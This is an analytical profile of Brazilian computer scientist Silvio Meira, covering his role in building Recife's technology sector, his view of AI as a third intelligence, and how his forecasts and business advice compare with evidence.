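# Silvio Meira on artificial intelligence, digital business and Brazil's technology strategy

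## Who is Silvio Meira, and from what position does he speak?

Silvio Romero de Lemos Meira (born 1955) is a Brazilian computer scientist and professor emeritus at the Federal University of Pernambuco (UFPE) in Recife. He helped build the city's technology industry, co-founding the innovation institute CESAR in 1996 and the technology park Porto Digital in 2000. He now works as a consultant and company director, and writes and speaks, mostly in Portuguese, about artificial intelligence, digital business and technology policy. He holds that AI is a new dimension of intelligence, alongside individual and group intelligence, that companies are wrong to treat it as a tool, and that Brazil has no technology strategy.

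Most of the information about Meira's early career comes from Meira himself. He described it at length in *Um realista esperançoso* ("A hopeful realist"), an interview with de Pierro (2021) for the science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*. Garcia, Almeida and colleagues retell much of it in *A Construção do Futuro Digital em uma Trajetória de Inovação e Impacto*, a 2025 conference paper that cites the interview. The paper is a tribute, and three of its four authors work at the UFPE computing centre that Meira helped to build, so its agreement with the interview is weak confirmation.

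### Engineer, academic, planner

Meira comes from Taperoá, a small town in the dry interior of Paraíba. His family moved around the Northeast every three years for his father's job with a commodities company, and Meira arrived in Recife while in secondary school. He then studied at the Aeronautics Institute of Technology (ITA), an engineering school in São Paulo state. He encountered his first computer there in 1973, an IBM 1130 with 16 kilobytes of memory. After discovering programming, he no longer wanted a career in engineering, but he still completed his degree in electronic engineering in 1977.

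Meira simulated network protocols for his master's at UFPE. He finished in 1981, two years late, because he was also setting up the university's first large computer, which had to handle payroll and enrolment as well as teaching. He then went to the University of Kent in England, where he completed a doctorate in 1985 under David Turner, a leading researcher in functional programming, which builds programs from mathematical functions. Neither degree involved machine learning. De Pierro lists Meira's specialities as programming, digital transformation, innovation and technology policy, so he speaks about AI as a software engineer and strategist.

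When he came home, the federal research council CNPq wrote to welcome him and told him he was the 49th person in Brazil with a doctorate in computing. Four of the 49 were at UFPE. With Clylton Fernandes, who had supervised his master's, and another colleague, Paulo Cunha, Meira drew up a plan to make Recife known for computing within 15 years. Their target was 20 doctorates by 2000. Meira typed the plan on his father's Olivetti and told de Pierro that he took it as his mission in life. The university sent dozens of students abroad for doctorates and counted on them to return, which was a slow method.

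Meira says the plan worked. He gave de Pierro no count for 2000, but by 2021 UFPE's Informatics Centre had close to 100 professors with doctorates and had trained more than 500 doctoral and 2,100 master's graduates. This experience seems to inform his later complaints about national policy. In the same interview, he argued that no company plans for a country's long term and that only the state can. His own example of long-term planning centred on a public university, with a target 15 years away and no return for most of that time.

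Meira says he began teaching at UFPE in 1985, while Garcia and colleagues give the date as 1978. Both may be right, since he also told de Pierro that he took the examination for a junior lectureship there around the time he started his master's.

### CESAR and Porto Digital

The university was soon producing more specialists than Pernambuco could employ. Meira estimates that about 60% of them left the state. Garcia and colleagues describe companies from the Southeast, especially São Paulo, hiring graduates in large numbers in the 1990s. More places on computing courses would only have led more graduates to leave. The founders of CESAR therefore set out to create local demand for specialists by bringing difficult problems from industry to Recife, solving them there, and letting new companies split off from the work.

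Meira, Fábio Silva and Ismar Kaufman founded CESAR, the Recife Center for Advanced Studies and Systems, in 1996. It is a private non-profit institute that funds itself through client fees for its projects and reinvests the proceeds in regional development. This structure kept it free of both public-sector procedure and shareholders seeking quick returns. Meira was its chief scientist until 2014. It has since added a teaching arm, CESAR School, which offers courses from first degrees to professional doctorates. Some academics disliked this direction and told Meira that a university should not train people for the market. He replied that the Informatics Centre had 270 student places, and that 270 people could hardly all become teachers and researchers.

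Porto Digital followed in 2000, founded by UFPE, CESAR, business associations, the city, the state government and Softex, a national programme to support Brazilian software. Most of the initial money came from the privatisation of the state's electricity company. The founders put the park in the Bairro do Recife, the run-down historic quarter by the old port, rather than next to a campus, where technology parks usually grow up. Meira says this was because UFPE lacked the resources to host everything, while Garcia and colleagues put more weight on a deliberate choice to revive the district. CESAR moved its entire staff there to get the park started, and restaurants and cafés followed, which nobody had planned.

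A non-profit body, the Núcleo de Gestão do Porto Digital, runs the park. It is an *organização social*, a private organisation that performs a public function under an agreement with government. Meira chairs its council, on which companies, universities and public authorities share the seats. The council sets policy and appoints the managers. Pierre Lucena, the park's president, manages it. In August 2026 he told Losada and Gazzi (2026), in *Porto Digital mira negócios mais complexos para impulsionar nova fase de crescimento*, that the next phase of growth would depend on entrepreneurship, AI, expansion into the interior of the state and closer ties with universities.

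The park has grown quickly by its own count. Meira put its 2019 revenue at R$2.5 billion, but the park's results presentation (Porto Digital, 2021) gives R$2.35 billion. Garcia and colleagues report R$6.2 billion for 2024. *Porto Digital Built a Tech Hub on a Tax Break* (Williams, 2026) has the newest figures, for the end of 2025, but they cover only companies and workers.

| Year | Companies | Workers | Revenue | Source |
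|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 344 (January 2021) | about 11,500 (January 2021) | R$2.5 billion | de Pierro |
| 2020 | 349 | – | R$2.86 billion | Porto Digital |
| 2024 | 475 | 21,551 | R$6.2 billion | Garcia and colleagues |
| 2025 | 541 | 24,079 | – | Williams |

On these numbers, revenue in 2024 was about two and a half times its 2019 level, mostly because the workforce nearly doubled. Revenue per worker rose by roughly a third, from about R$217,000 to R$288,000. The revenue figures are not adjusted for inflation.

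The trend calls for some caution because of how the park collects its data. For 2020 it surveyed 349 companies and 119 answered. For the others, it reused the previous year's figures if they had replied then, and otherwise entered zero revenue and three employees each. This makes each year's total conservative, if the companies' answers are accurate. But reported revenue can jump when more companies reply, even if their business hasn't changed. If the park still used this method in 2024, some of the growth since 2019 may come from better reporting.

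Júlio (2026), in *Pernambuco liderou empregos em Tecnologia da Informação no Nordeste em 2025*, reports about 22,000 formal jobs for information and communication technology professionals in all of Pernambuco. The park alone claims about 2,000 more, so the two counts must be measuring different things. The park may include sales and office staff, contractors, or people its companies employ elsewhere.

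The park has partly solved the problem it was meant to solve. It created thousands of jobs in Recife, with average pay that Meira put at four times that of the metropolitan area. But Júlio (2026), in *Pernambuco forma talentos em tecnologia, mas enfrenta desafio de manter profissionais*, reported in November that the state still struggles to keep the people it trains working in local companies, and that the industry remains concentrated in the capital. There is no recent figure to compare with the old 60%.

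It is also unclear how much of the park's success is due to the founders' idea. Garcia and colleagues credit Meira with seeing that skilled people, more than buildings or tax incentives, make such a cluster. But companies in the park have also paid a municipal services tax of 2%, a discount of up to 60%, and Williams treats that tax break as central to the park's success. Brazil's tax reform is now phasing it out. If companies stay and keep hiring without it, the founders' explanation will be much more convincing.

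### Present roles and interests

Meira retired from his full professorship at UFPE and took up several other posts. According to a 2020 speaker's biography from Enap, the federal school of public administration, he was a fellow and then faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Center, which studies the internet and society, from 2012 to 2015, and an associate professor at the FGV law school in Rio de Janeiro from 2014 to 2017. He is still an "extraordinary professor" at CESAR's school.

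The best recent evidence for Meira's business roles is CI&T's *Board of Directors* page, as it stood in July 2026. CI&T is a Brazilian software company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and Meira is an independent member of its board. According to the page, he also sits on the boards of the retailer Magazine Luiza and the homebuilder MRV, belongs to the innovation committee of Zro Bank, chairs the board of Porto Digital and is a founder of The Digital Strategy Company (TDS). The page is a reliable source for CI&T's own board, but its information about the other companies is second-hand and may be out of date. Brazil Journal, a business news site that interviewed Meira in early 2024, also listed the cybersecurity company Tempest among his boards, but CI&T's page does not mention it.

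Garcia and colleagues also give Meira a political post, a seat on the Council for Sustainable Economic and Social Development (CDESS), which advises the President of Brazil. Their paper is evidence that he held the seat in 2025, but it is uncertain whether he kept it in 2026.

TDS bears most directly on his opinions. Meira told de Pierro that it is a small business, begun inside CESAR, and the only place where he spends time solving concrete problems himself. Its clients range from start-ups to the National Confederation of Industry. It specialises in digital transformation, which Meira distinguishes from digitising. Digitising, for him, means adding a digital layer to an existing process. Transforming means asking whether the process suits digital competition at all and, if it doesn't, redesigning it, which usually requires building a good deal from nothing. Transformation is a much larger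 job, and the one for which a company is likely to want outside help.

Meira advises companies on the changes he recommends in public, sells services for making them, and helps to govern another company, CI&T, that does the same. In its *Form 20-F* (2026), an annual report to the American securities regulator, CI&T describes its main business as custom software, including machine learning and AI. In a notice about that filing, CI&T says it serves more than 100 large enterprises and fast-growing companies. An executive who accepts Meira's warning that businesses must rethink themselves around AI or disappear is more likely to hire TDS or CI&T. CI&T's interest is less simple, though, because its annual report also lists AI among the developments that could threaten its own business model.

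The same positions give him knowledge that most commentators lack. He told Brazil Journal that every company on whose board he sat was already working with AI models, and that the responsible ones were experimenting cautiously, looking at whether the models solved a problem, how fast and at what cost. This account comes from inside some large Brazilian businesses, but outsiders can seldom check it.

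### Where his views appear

Sources disagree on how much Meira has published. De Pierro credits him with 54 scientific articles, while Enap and Garcia and colleagues credit him with more than 300. The lower figure might leave out conference papers, which computer scientists publish in large numbers, but none of these sources defines what it includes. According to Garcia and colleagues, he also supervised 27 doctoral theses and 120 master's dissertations and wrote over 1,000 other texts on information technology and its effects. For many years he wrote regularly on a blog, "dia a dia, bit a bit" ("day by day, bit by bit"), and a site under his own name succeeded it.

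His books are more about business than computing. *Novos negócios inovadores de crescimento empreendedor no Brasil* (2013) is a guide for entrepreneurs, meant to raise questions more than answer them. *O que é estratégia?* ("What is strategy?") borrows its form from the terse numbered propositions of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* and defines strategy as a process that turns aspirations into capabilities. Garcia and colleagues date it to 2023, although they also cite a 2021 newspaper report of its launch. *Marketing do futuro* (2024) offers a method for marketing on platforms, which are digital systems where many parties trade or interact under an owner's rules.

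*Everything Platforms* (2025) is also about platforms. Meira posted it on SSRN, a repository that does not require peer review. Two other texts from 2025 are about AI. The title of *Inteligências social, artificial e individual* names his three dimensions of intelligence, and *The Red Swan of AI in Consulting* is about the industry he works in. TDS publishes both in its own online library.

He reaches a wider public through columns, talks and interviews, where he is blunter than he could be in a paper. In a conversation with Brazil Journal, for example, he called companies idiots for choosing the wrong kind of cloud service, compared the present state of AI to the Stone Age, and gave dates for what he expected to come next.

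## What does he say AI is, and have his predictions held?

Meira's central claim is that AI is a third dimension of intelligence, alongside individual and group intelligence. In his interview with Brazil Journal, he spoke of "intelligent and disembodied agents" and denied that AI is a technology or a platform.

The idea predates the interview. Meira, Neves and colleagues set it out in a TDS e-book, *inteligências individual, social e artificial* (2023), within about six months of ChatGPT's release. Garcia and colleagues list a 2025 text with almost the same title, so Meira seems to have kept to the idea.

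### A third intelligence

The e-book starts by distinguishing knowledge, the facts a person has gathered, from intelligence, the ability to apply them in a given situation. For example, someone who knows that a tomato is a fruit uses intelligence when they leave it out of a fruit salad. By this definition, a machine can be intelligent without an inner life. Meira and his co-authors see no sign of qualia, the felt side of experience, in present AI, and they suspect that AI can transform the economy without qualia.

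Meira and colleagues define individual intelligence as a person's capacity to learn, reason, solve problems and adapt. Social intelligence is the capacity of a group, such as a team of software specialists, to solve problems that no member could solve alone. Artificial intelligence is the capacity of machines to learn, adapt and, within limits, reason. To justify grouping the three, they appeal to the psychologist Howard Gardner, who divided intelligence into separate abilities such as the musical and the logical-mathematical. But Gardner was dividing up the abilities of a single person, and his theory gives no reason to add teams or machines, so the extension is only an analogy.

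Meira also uses the middle term, social intelligence, inconsistently. In another passage, he describes it as an innate human ability to read other people's emotions and intentions and to form bonds with them. That ability belongs to individuals, and Gardner had already listed it as interpersonal intelligence. Social intelligence adds a second dimension only when Meira uses it to mean the intelligence of groups.

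The three are supposed to work on the same decision. A strategist drafts some ideas from experience, a team improves them, and an AI system criticises the result and analyses the data. The AI could also go first, writing the questions and reading material that the group starts from. Meira concludes that AI works best as an extension of people, and that a company that simply feeds its existing processes into AI has misunderstood it.

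The advice to redesign the business doesn't depend on AI being a new dimension of intelligence. It would also follow if AI were just a powerful general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the usual example. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factories gained little from electricity while they merely swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor. In the interview, Meira himself compares AI to a technology with no intelligence, the combustion engine, which put the carriage makers out of business.

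Two of his points go further. He says that conventional business software follows rules that somebody wrote, while nobody knows in advance exactly what a language model will answer. He also says that AI can contribute at any stage of a decision, including choosing the questions, which no motor can do. These are good reasons to think AI is an unusual general-purpose technology, but it is less clear that they put it outside that category.

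The claim would be more informative if it predicted that people and AI together do better than either alone, and the e-book comes close to saying this. It cites a study of more than 1.2 million mammograms in which the combination did better than doctors or AI alone. In a later randomised trial in Sweden, reported by Gommers and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The trial had no group with AI alone, so it shows only that AI helped the doctors.

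The broader evidence is less favorable. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. This is a real problem for Meira, who recommends the three intelligences above all for decisions, although the experiments used older systems and mostly tested individuals, not teams.

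He has also used the word "tool" less consistently than his interview suggests. In it, he warned that people and companies who see AI as a set of tools and technology platforms will not survive. Yet the e-book, in a passage meant to calm fears of machines exterminating humanity, describes AI as "only" a tool like any other technology, with "only" in inverted commas, and elsewhere recommends it as a support platform. The e-book has five authors, and Meira may not have written these lines, but his name is on them. It is hard to believe that a company's survival depends on a distinction that he and his colleagues did not consistently make.

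He has a commercial interest here too, since the e-book ends by inviting readers to use strateegia, TDS's digital platform, to work with the three intelligences.

### Plato in 1,200 days

Meira told Brazil Journal that about 1,200 days would pass between the arrival of AI online and "the equivalent of a contemporary Plato". He based this forecast on the roughly 1,200 years between Linear B, the oldest known script for Greek, and Plato.

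That period ended on 14 March 2026, counting from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The interview is undated, but Meira discusses the 14 February 2024 ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot and the long-context version of Gemini, which Google announced a day later. The interview therefore took place around day 440 at the earliest, and his "400 days" is a round number. Brazil Journal's opening line gives AI another 800 days. Those ended in late April 2026 if counted from mid-February 2024, only about six weeks after the first deadline.

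The analogy gives no reason to expect one day of AI progress for each year of Greek history, so the number is best read as a vivid way of saying "very soon". The history is also weak. Palace officials used Linear B mainly for accounts, and the script died out around 1200 BC. The Greeks then went without writing for centuries before they adapted the Phoenician alphabet, in which Plato wrote.

Meira's only test of success was whether an AI system would create a theory when a person asked for one to fit a particular scenario and goal. He described this as already starting to happen ("And it does"). If producing a theory on request is enough, the forecast had come true, or nearly so, by the time he made it, because any chatbot of early 2024 could produce several paragraphs that looked like a theory. The test doesn't require the theory to be new, correct or interesting to anyone else.

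A fairer test would ask for a theory that experts find both original and right. Google researchers came close to this a year before the deadline. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses for a goal set by a scientist. When asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, the system proposed the explanation that a team at Imperial College London had confirmed in the laboratory but not yet published. The result is less impressive because the team had already published part of the idea. Even so, the system was given a scenario and a goal and produced a correct theory, much as Meira had described.

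The most impressive results came after the deadline. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other results in computer science depended. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true at once.

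That second result also counts against a prediction in the e-book. Meira and colleagues wrote that works created by AI without human guidance might lack intention, which would almost certainly make them irrelevant. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The algorithm is plainly relevant, whether or not the model had any intention.

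It is unclear whether any of this compares with Plato's work, since most of it answers questions that people had already asked. The same month, for example, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory grew out of work that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published in 1954. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the human work on which the proof rests. Plato is remembered largely for asking questions and for a way of thinking that others used for two thousand years, and no AI system has had time to show that kind of influence. Computers can check a proof within hours, but there is no comparable way to check a theory of justice.

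Meira's prediction came true by his own test, which was too easy, and arguably by a stricter one in science. In the ordinary sense of "a contemporary Plato", it had not come true by March 2026 and remains unproven in December. Still, he was closer to being right than many people who thought the idea absurd.

He had been more cautious himself less than a year earlier. The e-book describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, as being as far away as ever. It accepts that language models might lead to something resembling AGI in the coming years and, "almost certainly", decades. Meira doesn't explain how the two forecasts fit together, though a machine could perhaps write like Plato without being generally intelligent. He may have changed his mind. He told Brazil Journal that recent progress had surprised even people in the field.

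### Tokens and encyclopaedias

Meira's other dated forecasts are about the context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. He calls it "tokens per interaction" and told Brazil Journal that it defines how competent AI agents are. ChatGPT began with about 4,000 tokens. He said Gemini had reached 700,000, enough for 60% of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and he spoke of 40 million words.

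These figures are inconsistent. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 700,000 tokens hold roughly 525,000 words. If the whole encyclopaedia is 40 million words long, that is 1.3% of it rather than 60%, and Meira was out by a factor of about 46. If he meant that the 60% alone came to 40 million words, he was out by a factor of 76.

Part of the confusion may come from Google's announcement of a one-million-token window, which it said could hold over 700,000 words. Meira, or whoever edited the interview, may have mistaken the words for tokens. Correcting this makes little difference, since 700,000 words are still less than 2% of 40 million.

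| Context window | Tokens | English words, roughly | Compared with 40 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT at launch | 4,000 | 3,000 | under 0.01% |
| Gemini, by Meira's figure | 700,000 | 525,000 | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, 2025 | 10 million | 7.5 million | 19% |
| Lower end of his 2030 forecast | 1 billion | 750 million | 19 times |
| Lower end of his 2040 forecast | 1 trillion | 750 billion | about 19,000 times |

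Meira expects context windows of billions of tokens in 2030 and trillions in 2040. Meta advertised 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, and the American start-up Magic announced an experimental model with 100 million in 2024. A billion is a hundred times Meta's figure and ten times Magic's, so even a large increase during 2026 would leave models short of his 2030 forecast.

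The growth rate in the forecast is not extreme. Between ChatGPT's launch and Google's announcement, the largest available context windows doubled roughly every two months. To grow from Scout's 10 million to a billion by the end of 2030, they would need to double only every ten months, and then about once a year to reach a trillion by 2040.

The cost of computing is the bigger obstacle. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A window a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons. Other designs skip or compress some of them, but a model can then miss details in a long text. It is also unclear who would pay for a model to reread a billion tokens for every question when it could search them and load only the relevant passages.

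Meira wants a conversation that can draw on everything ever written in Portuguese. Search may well deliver that, but a context window of a few billion tokens would be too small. If a daily newspaper prints 50,000 words per issue, a century of that one paper comes to about 1.8 billion words, or 2.4 billion tokens. Meira also said that billions of tokens would capture almost all the relevant information humanity has ever produced, but Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion.

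The idea that the context window defines an agent's competence has held up less well than the forecasts. In mid-2024, Google offered developers a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a two-million-token window. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a window one-fifth that size and was far better at mathematics and programming. Much of the improvement came from training models to reason at length before answering. A larger window lets a model consult more material but doesn't improve its reasoning about that material.

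The same objection applies to what he expects by 2040. He said that models with context windows of trillions of tokens will build their own models of the world and change their own rules as the world changes, instead of guessing answers by probability. That would be a different kind of system, because training fixes a standard language model's internal settings and a longer text in the window doesn't change them. Researchers are working on models that keep learning after release, and they may succeed well before 2040, but Meira gives no reason why a longer window should bring this about.

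### Errors that will not end

When asked whether models would stop hallucinating, or making false statements with apparent confidence, Meira said that errors would not end. He argued that no model could ever understand the whole universe because doing so is computationally impossible.

Measurements from late 2026 support his conclusion. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model that fails to answer a factual question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put this "hallucination rate" at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

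The first figure means that Astra gave false answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were false. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to six of the other ten has a hallucination rate of 60%. A model that answers only 40 correctly and gives false answers to six of the other 60 has a rate of 10%, even though it has made the same number of false statements. The rate therefore needs to be read together with how many questions the model answers correctly.

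Meira's explanation does not easily account for the wide gap between these models. None of them understands the whole universe, yet one guesses about fifteen times as often as another when it lacks the answer. A model that lacks the answer can avoid an error by saying so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests encourage guessing, because they give no credit for "I don't know" and a guess is sometimes right. If so, developers can greatly reduce this kind of error without building a model that knows everything.

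Meira's own best example also counts against his explanation. He built an AI agent to act as a legal expert and gave it the entire Brazilian Constitution, but it still invented a passage. The agent had the correct text, so the error did not come from a universe too large to understand.

Meira is probably right that some errors will always remain, at least for open-ended questions about a changing world. In mathematics and programming, though, a separate program can often check the model's work and reject what fails, so fewer of its mistakes reach users. He prefers to call such models creative information systems, and he sees their errors as an opportunity for evolution. That view is reasonable for a tool that generates ideas, but much less reassuring for one used as a legal expert.

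### The first 100 million users

Meira told Brazil Journal that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than any other information system in history. By early 2024 this was no longer true if registrations count, because Meta's social network Threads had passed 100 million in five days the previous July, compared with about two months for ChatGPT.

He also said that those people were training the system for free rather than using it, and that later users even paid to do so. He is partly right. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and said it wanted feedback to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Its data policy, set out in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, has allowed it to train models on conversations from personal accounts, including paid ones, unless the user opts out. OpenAI added a simple switch for opting out only in April 2023, after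 ChatGPT had reached its first 100 million users.

But the policy only gives OpenAI permission to use conversations, and does not show how many it used or how much they improved later models. The claim also does not cover every paying customer, because OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default. The model that answered those first users had already learned language from a huge body of text, and people paid by OpenAI had trained it further by writing and ranking answers. It did not learn from conversations as they happened.

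Meira is also wrong to treat using and training as alternatives. When someone asked ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet formula, they got the formula and OpenAI got a record it could learn from. Whether that was fair depends on what the record was worth and whether the user knew about it. In early 2023, most users probably had not read the policy.

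## What does he tell companies and workers to do about AI?

Meira's advice about AI is largely the advice he was already giving about computers: companies should transform their processes and not merely digitise them.

### An engine that stays in contact

His clearest example of the difference comes from manufacturing. When de Pierro asked about "Industry 4.0", a common name for production built around connected machines, Meira replied that many Brazilian industrialists who talk about it are only digitising the previous kind of industry. He contrasted robots on the production line, which don't change what the factory sells, with an engine that keeps communicating with its manufacturer after the sale, so that the manufacturer can run its maintenance from the factory. The customer then pays for years of reliable running, and the manufacturer becomes partly a service company.

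Aircraft engine makers have long worked this way. In 1962 Bristol Siddeley, later part of Rolls-Royce, began charging operators of its Viper engine a fixed sum per flying hour to keep it working. Remote monitoring came decades later and made such contracts cheaper to honour. This fits what Meira told Carreira in 2021, in *Qual o papel do líder na transformação digital da sua empresa?*, that digital transformation is much more about transformation than about anything digital.

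In the same interview, he said that retailers who opened their first online shop during the pandemic had only caught up with 1994. He also warned that transformation shifts power inside a company, and that in many businesses the people who carry it out do not survive it. If he is right, managers have a good reason to settle for digitising the company rather than transforming it.

He told Brazil Journal that companies risk repeating the mistake with AI by taking their old processes and "artificialising" them. Empresas & Negócios (2025) reported data from Brazil's statistics office, IBGE, showing that the share of industrial firms using AI rose from 16.9% in 2022 to 41.9% in 2024. These figures can't show how many firms are making that mistake, because they count a firm that has bought a chatbot as a user just like one that has rebuilt its business.

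Meira advises companies to design new processes from scratch, which is risky because an old process often contains knowledge that nobody has written down. He also praised companies for experimenting cautiously. A company could follow both pieces of advice by trying new processes on a small scale before dropping the old ones, but he doesn't explain how it should decide when to switch.

### The carriage makers

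Meira told Brazil Journal that no maker of carriages or horse-drawn buses had gone on to build successful motor vehicles. He said they dismissed the combustion engine as noisy and unreliable while newcomers improved it over about 30 years.

The answer is wrong. Studebaker, founded in Indiana in 1852, was one of the world's largest wagon makers before it sold its first electric car in 1902 and its first petrol car in 1904. It made cars until 1966. William Durant, who founded General Motors in 1908, had made his fortune in carriages.

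The analogy holds in a weaker form, since most carriage makers did disappear. But Studebaker built on its wagon business rather than starting from scratch. It put its own bodies on chassis from another company, Garford, sold cars through its wagon dealers, bought a car manufacturer and kept making wagons until about 1920. An established company could approach AI in the same way, by reusing what it is good at and buying the rest.

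### How much did Magazine Luiza grow?

Meira's main example of success is the retailer Magazine Luiza, or Magalu. He told Brazil Journal that it began its transformation in 2011, rewrote everything digitally and became 50 times larger.

Mercado&Consumo traces the company's technology unit, LuizaLabs, to the same year. It began as a research and development department inside the retailer, with André Fatala as its first employee, and had 110 people by 2016. The company then decided to put all 270 of its technology staff under Fatala to support every department's transformation.

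This resembles a principle Meira explained to Carreira. He said a company has to let people at the edges of the business lead in solving the problems they find there, because otherwise management must direct everything and nothing is transformed. Magazine Você, an early project launched in 2011, fits this well because it let people sell the chain's goods through social networks. But Meira was speaking about companies in general. Magalu's experiments also had a powerful sponsor in Frederico Trajano, a member of the controlling family who became chief executive in 2016, so the case is at least as good an argument for support from the top.

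Meira did not say what had grown fifty times. The company's published results rule out the obvious candidates:

| Measure | 2011 | 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | R$6.4 billion | R$36.8 billion | 5.8 times |
| Total sales, including other sellers' goods in 2023 | R$7.6 billion | R$63 billion | 8.3 times |
| Physical stores | 728 | 1,286 | 1.8 times |

Consumer prices in Brazil roughly doubled over those years, so in real terms revenue almost tripled and total sales about quadrupled.

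Two other measures come closer to fifty. At its peak in late 2020, the company's market value was about 60 times its level at the 2011 stock market listing, but the company had lost more than 90% of that peak value by the time Meira spoke. He added that whether the market understood the company was "another problem". He more likely meant online sales. Fatala (2019) put these at R$7 billion in 2018, or 35.7% of total sales, and by 2023 they had reached about R$46 billion. That would be a fiftyfold increase if online sales in 2011 were a little over R$900 million, which is plausible for a chain of that size. Even so, the growth would be in only one sales channel, and some of those customers would otherwise have bought in the shops.

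The timing also makes it hard to credit the company's growth to digital transformation alone. Total sales were nearly R$20 billion in 2018, based on Fatala's figures, and R$56 billion in 2021, according to F3 Notícias. Much of that increase came during the pandemic, when shops closed and people bought online. The company's digital systems surely helped it benefit from that shift, but it was also acquiring other retailers, such as Netshoes and KaBuM!. Growth then slowed sharply, and the company lost almost R$1 billion in 2023 before returning to profit in 2024, on revenue of about R$38 billion.

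Meira has a stake in how people judge this record. Zonebourse's *Silvio Romero de Lemos Meira* dates his board seat to January 2017, so he joined after the transformation had started but helped oversee much of it.

### Renting AI or owning it

His most concrete advice is that small firms should use AI in the public cloud, where a provider handles training, configuration and security. He advises against this for banks, large retailers and big university systems, because they would pay for every input and output token.

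An invented example shows when this is right. Suppose a provider charges one dollar per million tokens, while running a comparable model in-house costs a million dollars a year in machines and staff. Owning becomes cheaper above a trillion tokens a year, or about 2.7 billion a day. A bank that handles a million conversations a day, at 3,000 tokens each, would use 3 billion tokens a day, so owning would be slightly cheaper. If the provider then cut its price by 90%, renting would be cheaper.

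Prices have fallen that fast. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. By July 2024 it was selling GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that could do many of the same jobs, for 15 cents. A large company may still want its own system to protect its data or to avoid depending on one supplier. But Meira's reason is the cost per token, which is a weak reason unless the company also compares it with the cost of owning a system.

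Brazil is also short of machines. *Inteligência Artificial e suas Implicações Econômicas*, a paper Meira wrote with Primo Braga, a former World Bank director, cites Meira's estimate that all of Brazil had fewer than 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent in 2024. Smaller models need only a few of these chips, but not many Brazilian companies could have run the largest models themselves.

Magalu did not follow his broader rule either, at least at first. Meira argues that a large company should not run on someone else's public cloud, since it could be selling such services to smaller firms. Yet in 2019, two years after Meira joined the board, Fatala wrote on a Google blog that Google's cloud products had helped the retailer's online business. Magalu has since launched Magalu Cloud and sells computing to other businesses, much as Meira recommends. Its earlier success suggests that renting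 cloud services did not hold back its growth.

### Markets of one

Meira expects companies to use AI to treat each customer as a separate market. He told Brazil Journal that the category "university professors who are 70 years old" would disappear, and that a company would serve him differently from another computing professor of the same age in the same part of Recife. To do this, it would gather a lot of information about each person and keep it consistent over a long conversation.

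Online shops have personalised their recommendations since the 1990s, but customers could seldom explain what a purchase was for. An AI agent can now ask them in conversation and remember the answer next time.

Customer categories are unlikely to disappear, though. One person's history is usually too short to predict what they will want next, so recommendation systems also use the behaviour of similar people. The categories become smaller and harder for the customer to see. This matters most when a company uses them to set a price or refuse a loan. Meira had told Carreira that AI trained on skewed data could deny people credit because of their colour or address, but he did not return to this danger when he recommended markets of one three years later.

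### Who answers for the chatbot

Meira warned companies against using AI to serve customers merely to save on staff. He cited a case in which, as he told it, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline blamed a system error, and the court made it pay.

The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is a little different. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the same website ruled this out. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

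Meira's practical lesson is right, but the case is weak evidence for his explanation that the airline did not understand how unpredictable AI is. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The chatbot may have followed an outdated script. How it worked made no difference to the tribunal, because a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

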